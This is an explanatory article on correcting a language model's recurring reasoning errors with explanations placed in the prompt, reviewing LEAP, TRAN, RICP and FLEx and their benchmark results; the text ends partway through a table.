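# Correcting a language model's recurring reasoning errors with explanations in the prompt

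## Recurring errors and what can be changed without training

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text. It computes how likely each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats until the answer is complete. Each piece, called a token, is a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a single character, and the program handles it as a number. Models have had trouble counting the letters in "strawberry", and one common explanation, recounted by the blogger minimaxir (2025), is that the word may reach the model as two tokens, "straw" and "berry".

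During training, a developer runs a language model over very large amounts of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. When the model is used, its weights stay fixed. A model in this state is called frozen, and only its input can vary. A mistake doesn't change a frozen model's weights, so the model answers the next similar question with the same weights. *FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason models often repeat a mistake across related questions.

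The prompt is the model's input. It contains the user's question and, in most products, a good deal of text that the user never sees, such as a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the product's operator puts before every conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began publishing the system prompts of its chat applications in August 2024 (Willison, 2024). These prompts give the current date and set rules on formatting and sensitive subjects, among much else. Developers who use a Claude model through Anthropic's programming interface do not get this text and can write their own.

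One way to correct a frozen model is therefore to write the correction into its prompt. Someone explains a few past mistakes in plain language, condenses these error explanations into a short text called a correction prefix, and places it before every new question.

### Recurring errors and chance slips

A correction prefix can only help with mistakes that recur. Models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs, and some wrong answers are due to chance. For example, minimaxir asked a range of models 100 times each how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ever got it wrong, and its errors were chance slips that varied between two and four.

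*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) documents a recurring error in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics. The study took school mathematics problems and generated roughly 100,000 variants of each by swapping names and numbers. In one variant, a woman makes coffee with teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in the ratio 15 to 1, using 736 teaspoons and cups in total, and the task is to find the number of teaspoons of sugar. There are 16 parts of 46 each, so the answer is 690. The model answered 360 because it converted the cup into 16 teaspoons, which the problem does not require. It repeatedly made this mistake when the ratio contained a single cup of water, and these variants accounted for 86% of its failures on the problem.

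The two kinds of error call for different remedies. Self-consistency, which means asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer, will remove most chance slips, but it will return 360 for the coffee problem however many times the question is asked. Kim and colleagues found that as they took the majority over more answers, the remaining failures became more concentrated on a few inputs.

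The share of a model's errors that recur depends on what counts as a repeat. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled two small open models repeatedly on the same problems. On a mathematics benchmark, 47% of the wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. On a programming benchmark, 77 to 78% of the failed programs reproduced the exact failing output of an earlier attempt. These are repeats on the same problem, but a correction prefix has to work on new problems.

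*MortarBench* (2026) comes closer to that need. It tests AI agents that handle mortgage applications, and it asks each question in two versions with different sets of documents. Google's Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong when it had got the first wrong as when it had got the first right. The ratio was 6.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a model from the French company Mistral; a ratio of 1 would mean that the two errors were independent. *MortarBench* attributes the overwhelming majority of the errors to consistent false beliefs. That may be too strong, since a question that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the other, which would by itself push the ratio above 1.

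As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may be ones they repeat. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with and without written-out reasoning. Reasoning made the models wrong less often, but when they were wrong, two independent attempts were more likely to give the same wrong answer. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports the same concentration and finds it stronger in larger models.

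### Why someone would leave the weights alone

Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on corrected examples, is the obvious alternative to prompting but is often unavailable. The companies behind the strongest models mostly sell access over the internet and keep the weights to themselves, so customers can change only what goes into the model. Even when the weights are available, fine-tuning can be too expensive. *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) attributes the popularity of prompting to the cost of fine-tuning models for each task. Corrected examples can also be hard to get. Avsian and colleagues point out that in a field where only specialists can say what went wrong, it may be infeasible to collect many explanations, though a handful is within reach.

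Another reason to use a correction prefix, unrelated to scarcity, is that it is ordinary text, which people can read, dispute, edit and delete. An update to the weights changes billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what the model has learned by looking at them.

Developers of commercial products use the same method. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes a prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.7, dated February 24, 2025, with an instruction to count letters by numbering each one before answering. The prompt for the next generation, Claude 4, no longer had the instruction, but Breunig (2025) found that the new model passed the strawberry test anyway, almost certainly because Anthropic had dealt with the error in training.

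The model must process the prefix again with every question, but in FLEx the prefix averages 162 tokens, which is short compared with a typical prompt. Several other methods also leave the weights unchanged. In self-refinement, the model revises its own draft. In retrieval, a search fetches solved examples that resemble the question. In activation steering, an engineer shifts the model's internal signals while it runs.

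### In-context learning, few-shot examples and chain-of-thought prompting

All of this relies on in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples or advice in its prompt without any change to its weights. The adaptation lasts only while that text is in the prompt.

The classic form uses few-shot examples, typically between three and eight questions with their correct answers. Zhang and colleagues write such a prompt as a simple chain,

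p = (x₁, y₁) ⊕ (x₂, y₂) ⊕ … ⊕ (xₖ, yₖ),

where each x is a question, each y its answer, and ⊕ means that one piece of text follows another. The new question goes at the end, and the model continues the pattern. Nobody states a rule. The model has to pick up the task from the examples, and the examples show only what correct work looks like.

Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. In a few-shot prompt, each example output y consists of a worked solution followed by the final answer. The method also works without examples ("zero-shot"), using a phrase such as "think step by step". A model computes each token from all the text before it, so the written steps become part of the input for the conclusion. Chain-of-thought prompting is the usual baseline for new methods in this field.

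What a model writes first can greatly affect whether its answer is right. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times in each condition. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. With no system prompt, the model got it right 0 times out of 20. With a system prompt that made it state the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it got it right 17 times. In all 17, the "task" line was about getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it was about getting the person there. Supplying facts instead, including that the car was in the driveway, raised the score to only 6 out of 20. This pilot study tested one question on one model, but it suggests that a model can have the relevant knowledge available and still not use it in its answer.

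Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested that idea on a larger scale. They built 1,145 questions in which numbers and distances distract from an unmet precondition. One example involves carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of twelve models answered 54.8% correctly, but the researchers selected questions that models fail, so this figure is a poor guide to performance in everyday use. They then took responses in which four of the models had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway. For each model, more than 90% of these responses became correct when the researchers pointed out the problem directly or asked about the fact without the surrounding story. Adding a single instruction to the system prompt also raised scores on the full benchmark for both models tested. The most effective instruction asked the model to check first whether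 the task was feasible, while a rigid format that required an explicit verdict helped least.

If many recurring errors are failures to apply something the model can already produce, a short text has a fair chance of correcting them. It is much less likely to correct an error that comes from missing knowledge or skill, unless it supplies what is missing. An instruction's effect can also depend on the rest of the prompt. In a follow-up to Jo's experiment, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same four-part instruction scored 20 out of 20 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when used alone, but 0 and 6 inside two longer prompts of the kind used in a working product.

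Telling a model about a specific mistake changes what it does next. Chen and colleagues found that a model repeated its previous wrong answer 62.8% of the time when that answer was in the prompt, and 35.9% of the time when the prompt also included feedback on it. But such feedback only helps with the problem it was written for. A correction prefix has to help with new problems, and whether it does needs to be tested.

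### How to test a correction

A prefix written after looking at certain questions will tend to do well on those questions. In the extreme case, it could list the answers, and a line like "for the coffee problem, say 690" would raise the score without correcting the model's reasoning. Researchers therefore divide the questions beforehand. They run the model on one part, the training split, and write the prefix from the errors it makes there. Then, without changing the prefix further, they measure its effect on held-out tasks, which are questions that played no part in writing or choosing it. Anyone who drafts fifty prefixes and keeps the one that scores best on the test questions has used those questions to build the method, even if they didn't look at them while writing.

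The baseline is the same model on the same held-out tasks without the prefix, and everything else should stay the same. In the FLEx experiments, both conditions share a system prompt that asks the model to show its reasoning step by step and mark its final answer. The only difference is whether the condensed explanations follow. If the conditions differed in other ways, a gain could come from a better answer format or from the request to reason.

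A rise in the overall score can also conceal damage, because a prefix may correct some answers and spoil others. Wu and colleagues put this as an identity. Let R be the share of questions that the model fails without the prefix and solves with it, and Q the share that it solves without the prefix and fails with it. Then

gain = R − Q.

If a prefix corrects 12 wrong answers in 100 questions but makes 7 right answers wrong, accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, the same as if it had corrected 5 and made none wrong. Someone who has to rely on the model would want to know which of these happened.

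Researchers report improvements in percentage points, which are the difference between two percentages, or as a percentage change, which is relative to the starting value. With the FLEx prefix, Google's Gemma-12B went from 68.7% to 84.9% correct on CounterBench, a test of reasoning about what would have happened under other circumstances. That is a gain of 16.2 percentage points, or a 24% rise in accuracy. The share of wrong answers fell from 31.3% to 15.1%, a 52% reduction in errors. The gap between the point gain and the error reduction can be even larger when accuracy is already high. For example, a model that improves from 96% to 98% gains two points and halves its errors. Researchers sometimes mix up the units. Zhang and colleagues report that their method improved GPT-4 "by 7.5%" on the reading test DROP, where its score rose from 72.05% to 79.55%. The gain was 7.5 percentage points,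 or about 10% of the starting accuracy.

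## LEAP: principles a model writes from its own mistakes

The GPT-4 gain on DROP comes from LEAP, short for Learning Principles, a method Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It starts from the few-shot examples a developer would put in the prompt anyway, usually three questions with worked answers. The model attempts these questions many times, explains its mistakes and turns the explanations into advice. That advice stays in the prompt for the whole test set.

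### How the method works

For each example question, the model writes 15 answers. Its prompt contains only the question and an instruction to think step by step, not the worked solution. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, is set above zero so the answers differ. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and keeps the answers that are wrong.

The same model then receives each wrong answer with the question, the correct answer and the correct reasoning. It has to explain why the answer is wrong and state a general principle that would prevent such errors in future. Zhang and colleagues call these low-level principles. In a final request, the model condenses them into a short list of high-level principles, which should no longer depend on the particular examples. The paper describes a list of about five, but the prompt allows eight, and the published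 lists all have eight.

Either kind of list can go into the final prompt. If p is the ordinary few-shot prompt and L the list of principles, the new prompt is

p′ = L ⊕ p.

The worked examples remain, so a comparison between p′ and p measures what the principles add.

The procedure takes about 34 calls to the model: 3 to produce the mistakes, about 30 to explain them and 1 to condense the explanations. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OPRO, a method that searches for a better prompt by scoring candidates on training questions, needs between 1,500 and 27,000 calls. In their main experiments they used a single model for all the steps, so any gain there can't come from a stronger model's knowledge. The only outside information is the correct answers, which matter because earlier studies that they cite found that models did not get better at reasoning by reviewing their own work without feedback.

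### From a mistake to a new question

Zhang and colleagues illustrate LEAP with a question that asks for the logarithm of 9 to base 1/3, meaning the power to which 1/3 must be raised to get 9. The answer is −2, but in one attempt the model answered 2, which would be right for base 3. After being shown the correct solution, the model wrote that one must calculate the powers of the base accurately, and it restated the definition of a logarithm.

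The new question asks for the logarithm of 125√5 to base √5. With only the worked examples in its prompt, the model correctly rewrote 125√5 as 5^(7/2), but then solved for a power of 5 instead of a power of √5 and answered 7/2. With the principle added, it again reached 5^(7/2), then used (√5)^7 = 5^(7/2) to answer 7.

The model dropped a minus sign in the first mistake and a square root in the second. In both cases, it replaced the base in the question with a more convenient one. A note about minus signs would have fitted the first mistake but been useless for the second, so the explanation has to be general enough to apply to other questions while still being specific.

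### Low-level and high-level principles

The condensing step often made the principles too general. Zhang and colleagues publish GPT-4's high-level lists for the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks chosen for their difficulty, and nearly half of the lists contain almost nothing about the task. For questions about dates, GPT-4 advised clear and concise responses, relevance, and engagement with the user. Two lists include the advice to have no more than eight principles, which GPT-4 evidently took from the condensing prompt.

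Other lists are specific. For the task of naming a shape from the commands that draw it, GPT-4 wrote principles on how to count the sides and avoid counting the starting point twice. With this list its accuracy rose from 54.4% to 58.8%. But accuracy also rose on a task about putting seven objects in order, where the list was generic. It went from 56.8% to 59.6%, a gain of 7 questions out of 250. A gain of this size is therefore weak evidence that the model applied a lesson from its mistakes.

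Neither kind of principle did consistently better. Zhang and colleagues recommend trying both on a separate set of validation questions and keeping the better one.

### Results on the models of 2023

Besides BIG-Bench Hard, the LEAP evaluation covers four benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and DROP questions require numerical and logical reasoning about a passage of text. GSM8K consists of school word problems and MATH of competition problems. The models all date from 2023. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers with few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, low-level principles and high-level principles, in that order.

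| Model | HotpotQA | DROP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 29.10 → 32.60 / 30.35 | 63.20 → 63.35 / 63.00 | 76.4 → 77.4 / 76.6 | 55.6 → 56.1 / 56.5 |
| GPT-4 | 36.35 → 39.30 / 39.65 | 72.05 → 79.55 / 78.60 | 93.6 → 94.2 / 93.8 | 63.5 → 64.5 / 64.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 38.10 → 37.85 / 38.75 | 83.40 → 83.60 / 80.00 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude-2 | not tested | not tested | 84.3 → 82.7 / 83.8 | 43.2 → 42.7 / 43.4 |
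| Gemini Pro | 28.25 → 23.70 / 25.50 | 64.60 → 67.15 / 67.60 | 77.8 → 77.3 / 78.7 | 31.1 → 29.7 / 30.3 |

GPT-4's gain on DROP is by far the largest, and it came from the four low-level principles. Two concern the context of the question, one is to prefer figures stated in the passage to figures that must be inferred, and the fourth is to end with the answer as a single number in a box. Zhang and colleagues did not test the four separately, so some of the 7.5-point gain may come from answers that the scoring program could now read. When they tried to reproduce a rival method, small changes to the code that extracts the final answer moved GSM8K scores by more than 10 points.

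In mathematics, the gains were about a point or less, and six of the eight LEAP scores for Claude-2 and Gemini Pro were below the baseline. GPT-4's 0.6-point gain on GSM8K corresponds to 8 of 1,319 questions.

The paper's main results for BIG-Bench Hard look better than its results across all 27 tasks. The main results cover 14 tasks on three models, and at least one kind of principle beat the baseline in 37 of the 42 cases. Zhang and colleagues chose these tasks because they showed the most meaningful differences. On the other 13 tasks, reported in an appendix, at least one kind beat the baseline in only 10 of 39 cases, and both kinds scored below it in 17. Counting the better of the two kinds also favours LEAP, since it has two chances to beat a single baseline score.

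Another table in the appendix shows how individual answers changed, apparently for GPT-3.5-turbo. On a task about the timing of events, the principles corrected 31 wrong answers and made 10 correct ones wrong. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, they corrected 14 and spoiled 38. Over all 27 tasks, they corrected 303 and spoiled 345, a small net loss.

### Why some models did not benefit

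Gemini Pro lost 4.55 points on HotpotQA with its low-level principles and 2.75 with the high-level ones. Zhang and colleagues considered its principles correct and useful, but too closely tied to the examples, too wordy and too similar to one another to help with other questions. This may be part of the reason, but GPT-4 gained about 3 points on HotpotQA with low-level principles that are at least as closely tied to their examples (one discusses the inspiration for characters in *The Simpsons*). The difference may therefore lie in how the two models use the principles.

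When Zhang and colleagues removed the worked examples and kept only the principles, the contrast between GPT-4 and Gemini Pro grew. GPT-4's score on HotpotQA still rose, from 27.80% to 31.20% with the low-level list, while Gemini Pro's fell from 19.75% to 3.30%.

Llama-2-chat-70B, an open-weights model, provides the clearest evidence that writing good principles and following them are separate abilities. Zhang and colleagues gave it either its own principles or principles written by GPT-4. On GSM8K it scored 52.5% without principles, at most 50.6% with its own and at most 51.0% with GPT-4's. It also did worse on MATH with either set. They report that open models wrote useful principles but did not follow them when answering. On some tasks the extra text made Llama-2 repeat the formatting instructions or make up new questions instead of answering. Its accuracy on questions about sports fell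 from 82.4% to 4.13% with low-level principles.

### LEAP on newer models

Two research groups have since used LEAP as a baseline for their own methods. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, compared it with few-shot chain-of-thought prompting on seven benchmarks, including DROP and HotpotQA. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, tested it on trip planning, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They cut off the reasoning after at most 800 tokens in planning and 1,600 in the other two, and had the model answer from what it had written. The scores below are averages over each group's benchmarks. The trip-planning score is the share of the traveller's requirements that the plan satisfies.

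| Model | Tested by | Chain of thought | With LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Lee and colleagues | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Lee and colleagues | 61.1 | 60.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lee and colleagues | 43.4 | 42.9 |
| Grok-3 | Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| Grok-3-mini | Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues | 87.1 | 90.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues | 37.7 | 37.7 |
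| GPT-oss-20B | Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues | 32.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4o | Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues | 37.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues | 42.6 | 50.9 |

Lee and colleagues did not reproduce the large gain on DROP. In their test, GPT-4o rose from 80.4% to 81.0%, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 76.5% to 75.4% and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.1% to 57.0%.

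The scores under a token limit vary much more. In trip planning, Grok-3 rose from 74.7 to 87.9, while GPT-oss-20B fell from 51.5 to 36.1. Most of Llama-3.3's overall gain comes from mathematics, where the test has only 30 problems. Advice that helps a model reach an answer sooner may also matter more under a token limit, so these gains may not carry over to a model without one. The original explanation, that LEAP needs a model good at following instructions, does not account for the pattern. GPT-4o follows instructions far better than Llama-2 did, but it gained nothing in one test and lost in the other.

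### TRAN: rules from a stream of mistakes

In LEAP, the model writes its list of principles once and does not update it. *Smarter by the Moment* (2026) therefore groups LEAP with offline methods, which do not learn from the questions that arrive during use. Yang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Failures Pave the Way*, had already described a method for learning during use, Tuning-free Rule Accumulation (TRAN). In their setting, questions arrive one after another, and the model receives the correct answer to each after responding.

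In TRAN, when the model gets a question wrong, it explains the correct answer and rewrites the explanation as "if …, then …" rules. It then retries the question with each rule in its prompt, and only the rules that lead to the right answer are kept. FLEx applies a similar check to explanations written by people. If no rule works, TRAN stores the mistake, looks up similar stored ones and has the model write a rule that covers several of them. For each new question, a keyword search picks the three most relevant rules.

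Yang and colleagues tested TRAN with GPT-3.5-turbo on BBQ-Lite, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Accuracy averaged 75.4% with a plain prompt, 85.3% with chain-of-thought prompting and 91.6% with TRAN. When the prompt included four retrieved examples, TRAN raised accuracy by only 3.6 points, from 88.7% to 92.3%. Rules of this kind suit the benchmark because many of its questions give too little information to answer, and the correct choice is to say so. A single rule against assuming that someone is poor or rich can cover many of these questions. On three text-classification tasks, where no such rule applies, TRAN improved on a plain prompt by between 0.4 and 2 points.

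TRAN prunes its collection of rules as it grows. The model compares each new rule with similar old ones, and where two are identical or contradict each other, TRAN keeps only the newer one. It also caps the collection at 100 rules and drops those unused the longest. Without the cap, accuracy on questions about disability fell from 88.2% to 83.7%, although the cap had removed only 39 rules. A collection of 20 rules still gave most of the benefit. Bad lessons remain a problem for such collections. *ATTUNE* (2026), which describes a system of agents that speed up the training of language models, checked the lessons from earlier runs against the records and found that about a fifth were wrong. ACE, a more recent method, is designed for notes that grow over long use.

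In another experiment, Yang and colleagues relabelled every tweet with a hashtag as offensive, to see whether TRAN would discover an arbitrary rule. TRAN raised accuracy on the relabelled tweets from 16.8% to 26.5%. The model wrote a rule close to the true one, that tweets with a *controversial* hashtag are likely to be offensive. When the researchers supplied the true rule, accuracy passed 80%. The model could follow the right rule but had failed to write it, which is the reverse of Llama-2's difficulty with GPT-4's principles.

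### RICP: a teacher's principles, chosen for each question

If a model can follow better rules than it can write, a stronger model could write them. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) do this with RICP in *Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes*, using GPT-4-Turbo as the teacher and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo as the students. RICP also addresses what Sun and colleagues see as two weaknesses of LEAP, namely that every question gets the same principles and that these may cover only a few kinds of error.

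The student first works through a training set. GPT-3.5-Turbo made 1,622 mistakes on the mathematics questions, and for each one the teacher wrote a short description of the cause, such as overlooked details, and several pieces of advice. An algorithm then groups the mistakes by cause. The teacher uses samples from every group to write task-level principles, which go into the prompt for all questions. For each new question, RICP also retrieves the most similar past mistakes from every group, removes repeated advice and adds some of the rest to the prompt as question-level principles. This last step adds little computation because it doesn't use the teacher.

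In one example, a pizza delivery costs $15, the customer wants to tip a fifth of that, and the question is how much to pay in total. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered $3, which is only the tip. It answered $18 when given the retrieved advice, which included a reminder to check that a calculation has every component, such as a base fee.

RICP raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score on seven benchmarks from 55.3% to 59.6% without worked examples in the prompt, and from 61.1% to 63.6% with them. Qwen-Turbo gained 2.3 and 1.8 points in the same two settings. The largest single gain was 7 points, on the algebra benchmark AQuA. The mathematics mistakes all came from GSM8K questions, so the advice carried over to other sets of problems. But on GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained only 1 point from RICP, the same as LEAP had gained with three examples and no teacher. Sun and colleagues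 did not run LEAP for comparison.

Collecting more mistakes did not produce better principles. Sun and colleagues varied the number of mistakes from 500 to 3,000 on a logic benchmark, and Qwen-Turbo's accuracy with worked examples was 48.2% with either number. Retrieving too many pieces of advice also lowered accuracy. Sun and colleagues list the need for a much stronger teacher as a limitation, and a developer who already uses the strongest available model has no such teacher.

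### Does the choice of principles matter?

Sun and colleagues tested whether retrieval helped by replacing the retrieved advice with advice picked at random. Accuracy fell on both benchmarks they tried, sometimes below the score with no principles.

*Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) found that whether rules need to be relevant to the question depends on the task. Its method collects rules from good and bad attempts while the model is in use. On GSM8K, random rules did almost as well as retrieved ones (87.41% against 87.49%), and both were well above the 82.49% baseline. On open-ended finance questions, random rules lowered the score from 0.286 to 0.267. The proposed explanation is that general advice about care and logic suits almost any school math problem, whereas finance questions need advice that fits the question.

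*PRICoT* (Yamazaki, Takeda and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o draft an answer, retrieve principles from past questions on which its reasoning was similar, and then answer again. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 51.0% with principles from past failures and 51.2% with principles from past successes, about four more correct answers out of 198 in each case. On AQuA, which GPT-4o could mostly solve already, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.5% with principles from failures and 84.0% with principles from successes. The baseline answered each question only once, so part of these gains may come from the second attempt rather than the principles.

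## FLEx: how a few human explanations become a prompt prefix

FLEx, short for Few-shot Language Explanations, has people explain the model's mistakes, whereas LEAP, TRAN and RICP use a language model. Avsian and colleagues published the method in January 2026 for fields where explanations are scarce. It needs only 4 to 11 explanations for each model and task. A clustering program selects the errors to explain, and a separate language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, condenses the explanations into 50 candidate prefixes. The last step picks one by comparing how the texts change the frozen model's internal state.

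### Collecting the errors

The frozen model first answers every question in a training split, using chain-of-thought prompting so that people can later see how it reasoned. The temperature is 0, so the model would normally give the same response again. A scoring function S then compares each response r with the reference answer y, and returns 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. With x for the question, the set of errors is

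E = {(x, r, y) : S(r, y) = 0}.

What counts as an error depends on the benchmark. On CounterBench, S checks a yes-or-no answer, and on GSM8K it checks a number. On ReasonIF, S checks whether the model followed instructions about how to write its reasoning, not whether the answer is correct. In one example, the prompt required capital letters throughout. The model solved the geometry problem correctly but wrote the variable d in lower case, so the response counted as an error. S also returns 0 whenever a response lacks the tags that should enclose the final answer, so E can include responses with sound reasoning but the wrong format.

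The size of E varies widely. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions and CounterBench has 200. ReasonIF came without a training split, so Avsian and colleagues built one of 100 questions with the same mix of constraints as the test. If models fail about as often on the training questions as on the test, the smallest Gemma model makes roughly 4,000 errors on GSM8K, and the largest Qwen model makes about 13 on ReasonIF.

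### Grouping similar errors

FLEx sorts the errors into groups, and people explain one error from each group. Explaining 4,000 errors by hand would be impractical, and a small random sample might miss a common type of error.

To sort the errors, a program has to express each one as numbers, and FLEx takes these numbers from the frozen model itself. A language model is a stack of layers. For every token in its input, it keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers (a vector) that each layer updates. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model turns the vector that leaves the last layer into its prediction of the next token. In GPT-2-XL, an older model they studied, each vector has 1,600 numbers. The layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state of the last token can depend on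 all the text before it.

FLEx gives the model the question followed by its own wrong response, and records the last token's hidden state after the final layer. If φ stands for this operation, and ⊕ for joining two texts as before, each error becomes a vector

e = φ(x ⊕ r),

or a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. Errors whose points lie close together count as similar.

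Avsian and colleagues interpret these vectors as the model's own representation of its errors. However, the vectors come from the hidden state the model would use to predict what follows a finished answer. Because the prompts require every response to end with the same closing tag, part of each vector probably reflects how the text will end, and errors with similar vectors can have different causes.

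The grouping itself uses k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k clusters. It starts with k centres spread out among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. The aim is to make the clusters tight, which means a low value of

I(k) = Σ |e − μ(e)|².

The sum runs over all errors, and μ(e) is the centre of the cluster that contains e. This quantity is called the inertia.

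Inertia falls as the number of clusters, k, increases, and reaches zero when every error has its own cluster, so FLEx uses the elbow rule to choose k. It runs k-means for every k from 2 to 20 (or to the number of errors, if there are fewer than 20) and plots the inertia against k. It then draws a straight line between the two ends of the curve and chooses the k whose point lies farthest from that line. This point marks the bend in the curve, beyond which more clusters reduce the inertia only a little. Across the 33 combinations of 11 models and 3 benchmarks, the rule chose between 4 and 11 clusters, with an average of 7.

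Schubert (2022) argues in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that the rule has no theoretical support and that researchers should reject conclusions based on it. K-means always returns exactly k clusters, which can look like success even when the data contain no groups.

A short calculation shows how this could affect FLEx. For points scattered evenly over a square, with no groups, the inertia falls roughly in proportion to 1/k. The straight line from k = 2 to k = 20 then drops from 0.5 to 0.05. The curve is furthest below the line at k = 6, where the line is at 0.4 and the curve at 0.167, so the rule picks 6. If the inertia falls more slowly than 1/k, as it tends to do in many dimensions, the rule picks 7 or 8. FLEx used 6, 7 or 8 clusters in 22 of its 33 combinations.

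The number of clusters is therefore weak evidence of how many distinct kinds of failure a model has. Avsian and colleagues report that smaller models tend to have more clusters because their errors are more varied, but Qwen-0.5B, the smallest model they tested, had only 4 on CounterBench. Still, real groups may not be necessary for choosing which errors to explain. Even if the errors have no natural groups, k-means divides them into regions, and taking one error from each region gives a spread of examples. Errors chosen this way led to better prefixes than errors chosen at random.

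FLEx takes the error closest to the centre of each cluster, as the most typical one, and keeps the next four in reserve. This works well when a cluster has several hundred errors. The largest Qwen model had 6 clusters on ReasonIF, so with about 13 errors, the average cluster would contain only about two, leaving one in reserve instead of four.

### Explaining an error until the model corrects it

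An annotator reads the question and the wrong response, and writes an explanation f of what went wrong. The researchers add it after the wrong response and run the model again. The explanation is verified if the new answer is correct:

S(M(x ⊕ r ⊕ f), y) = 1,

where M is the frozen model. If the answer is still wrong, the annotator revises the explanation and tries again. After several failures, the annotator drops the error and moves on to the next closest one in the same cluster.

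In an example from GSM8K, 88 dogs are in a park and 12 of them are running. Half of "them" are playing with toys and a fourth are barking, and the question is how many dogs are doing nothing. The model took "them" to mean the 12 running dogs. It counted 6 dogs playing and 3 barking, added the 12 running to get 21, and subtracted that from 88 to answer 67. The annotator replied that the model had misread the problem and that the fractions refer to all 88 dogs. The model then counted 44 dogs playing, 22 barking and 12 running, for a total of 78, and gave the expected answer, 10.

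The model's first reading of "them" was grammatically possible, but under that reading its arithmetic counted some dogs twice. If the playing and barking dogs were among the 12 runners, only 12 dogs would be busy and 76 would be idle. The annotator didn't mention the double counting. The reference answer also adds up the groups, on the unstated assumption that no dog does two things at once.

From this explanation, the model can mainly learn how GSM8K uses such phrases, which helps with other GSM8K questions written in the same way. Applied as a general rule, "fractions refer to the whole group" would cause errors whenever a question asks about half of a smaller group. A condensed version of the explanation has to avoid being too general, which was also a problem for LEAP's high-level principles.

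The second example is from *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed to test reasoning from formal rules. Its events have invented names so that a model cannot fall back on what it knows about the world. In this question, Blorn causes Fizo, and either Fizo or Blorn causes Plim. Plim causes Quaz, which causes Skul, which causes Jext. Blorn has a 40% chance of occurring, and we observe Plim. Would Jext occur if Fizo had not?

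The first step in solving it is to work out what happened. Plim occurred, so Fizo or Blorn must have occurred. The only cause of Fizo is Blorn, so Blorn occurred in either case, and its 40% chance no longer matters. The second step is to remove Fizo and leave Blorn in place. Blorn is enough to cause Plim, and the chain continues to Jext, so the answer is yes.

The model answered no, and its response had two faults. It reasoned that because Blorn causes Fizo, Fizo would still occur, which undoes the hypothetical change in the question. It then concluded that Jext would still occur, but gave the opposite as its final answer.

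In the explanation, the annotator addressed the first fault, writing that the model had assumed either that Plim requires Fizo or that Blorn makes Fizo unavoidable, whereas the question is about a case in which something prevents Fizo. Only the second assumption fits the model's response, because the model had written that either cause could produce Plim. The annotator did not mention that the model's reasoning contradicted its final answer. The model still changed its answer to yes, and the explanation passed.

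This check is easy to pass on a yes-or-no question. The explanation begins by telling the model that it made an error, so the model can switch to the other answer without using the rest of the explanation. On GSM8K, where an answer can be any number, knowing that the first attempt was wrong is not enough to find the right answer. But the annotator of the dogs problem supplied the key step, leaving only simple arithmetic.

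A verified explanation is therefore one that was enough to correct a particular answer. It may misdiagnose the error or fail to help with other questions. The check is more informative when an explanation fails it, because an explanation that cannot correct the answer it was written for is unlikely to correct others. Unlike in TRAN's check, the prompt also includes the model's wrong answer and a comment on it.

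### Fifty candidate summaries

Avsian and colleagues then give GPT-4o mini all the verified explanations for one model and benchmark, each with its question and wrong response, and ask it to condense them. They wrote three of the five instructions they use for this, and GPT-4o mini wrote the other two. They run each instruction ten times at a temperature of 1, so that the results differ, which gives 50 candidates. The table shows how often each instruction produced the candidate that FLEx chose.

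| Instruction | Written by | Requested text | Share of chosen summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet Rules | Researchers | The most important ideas to remember, as bullet points | 32% |
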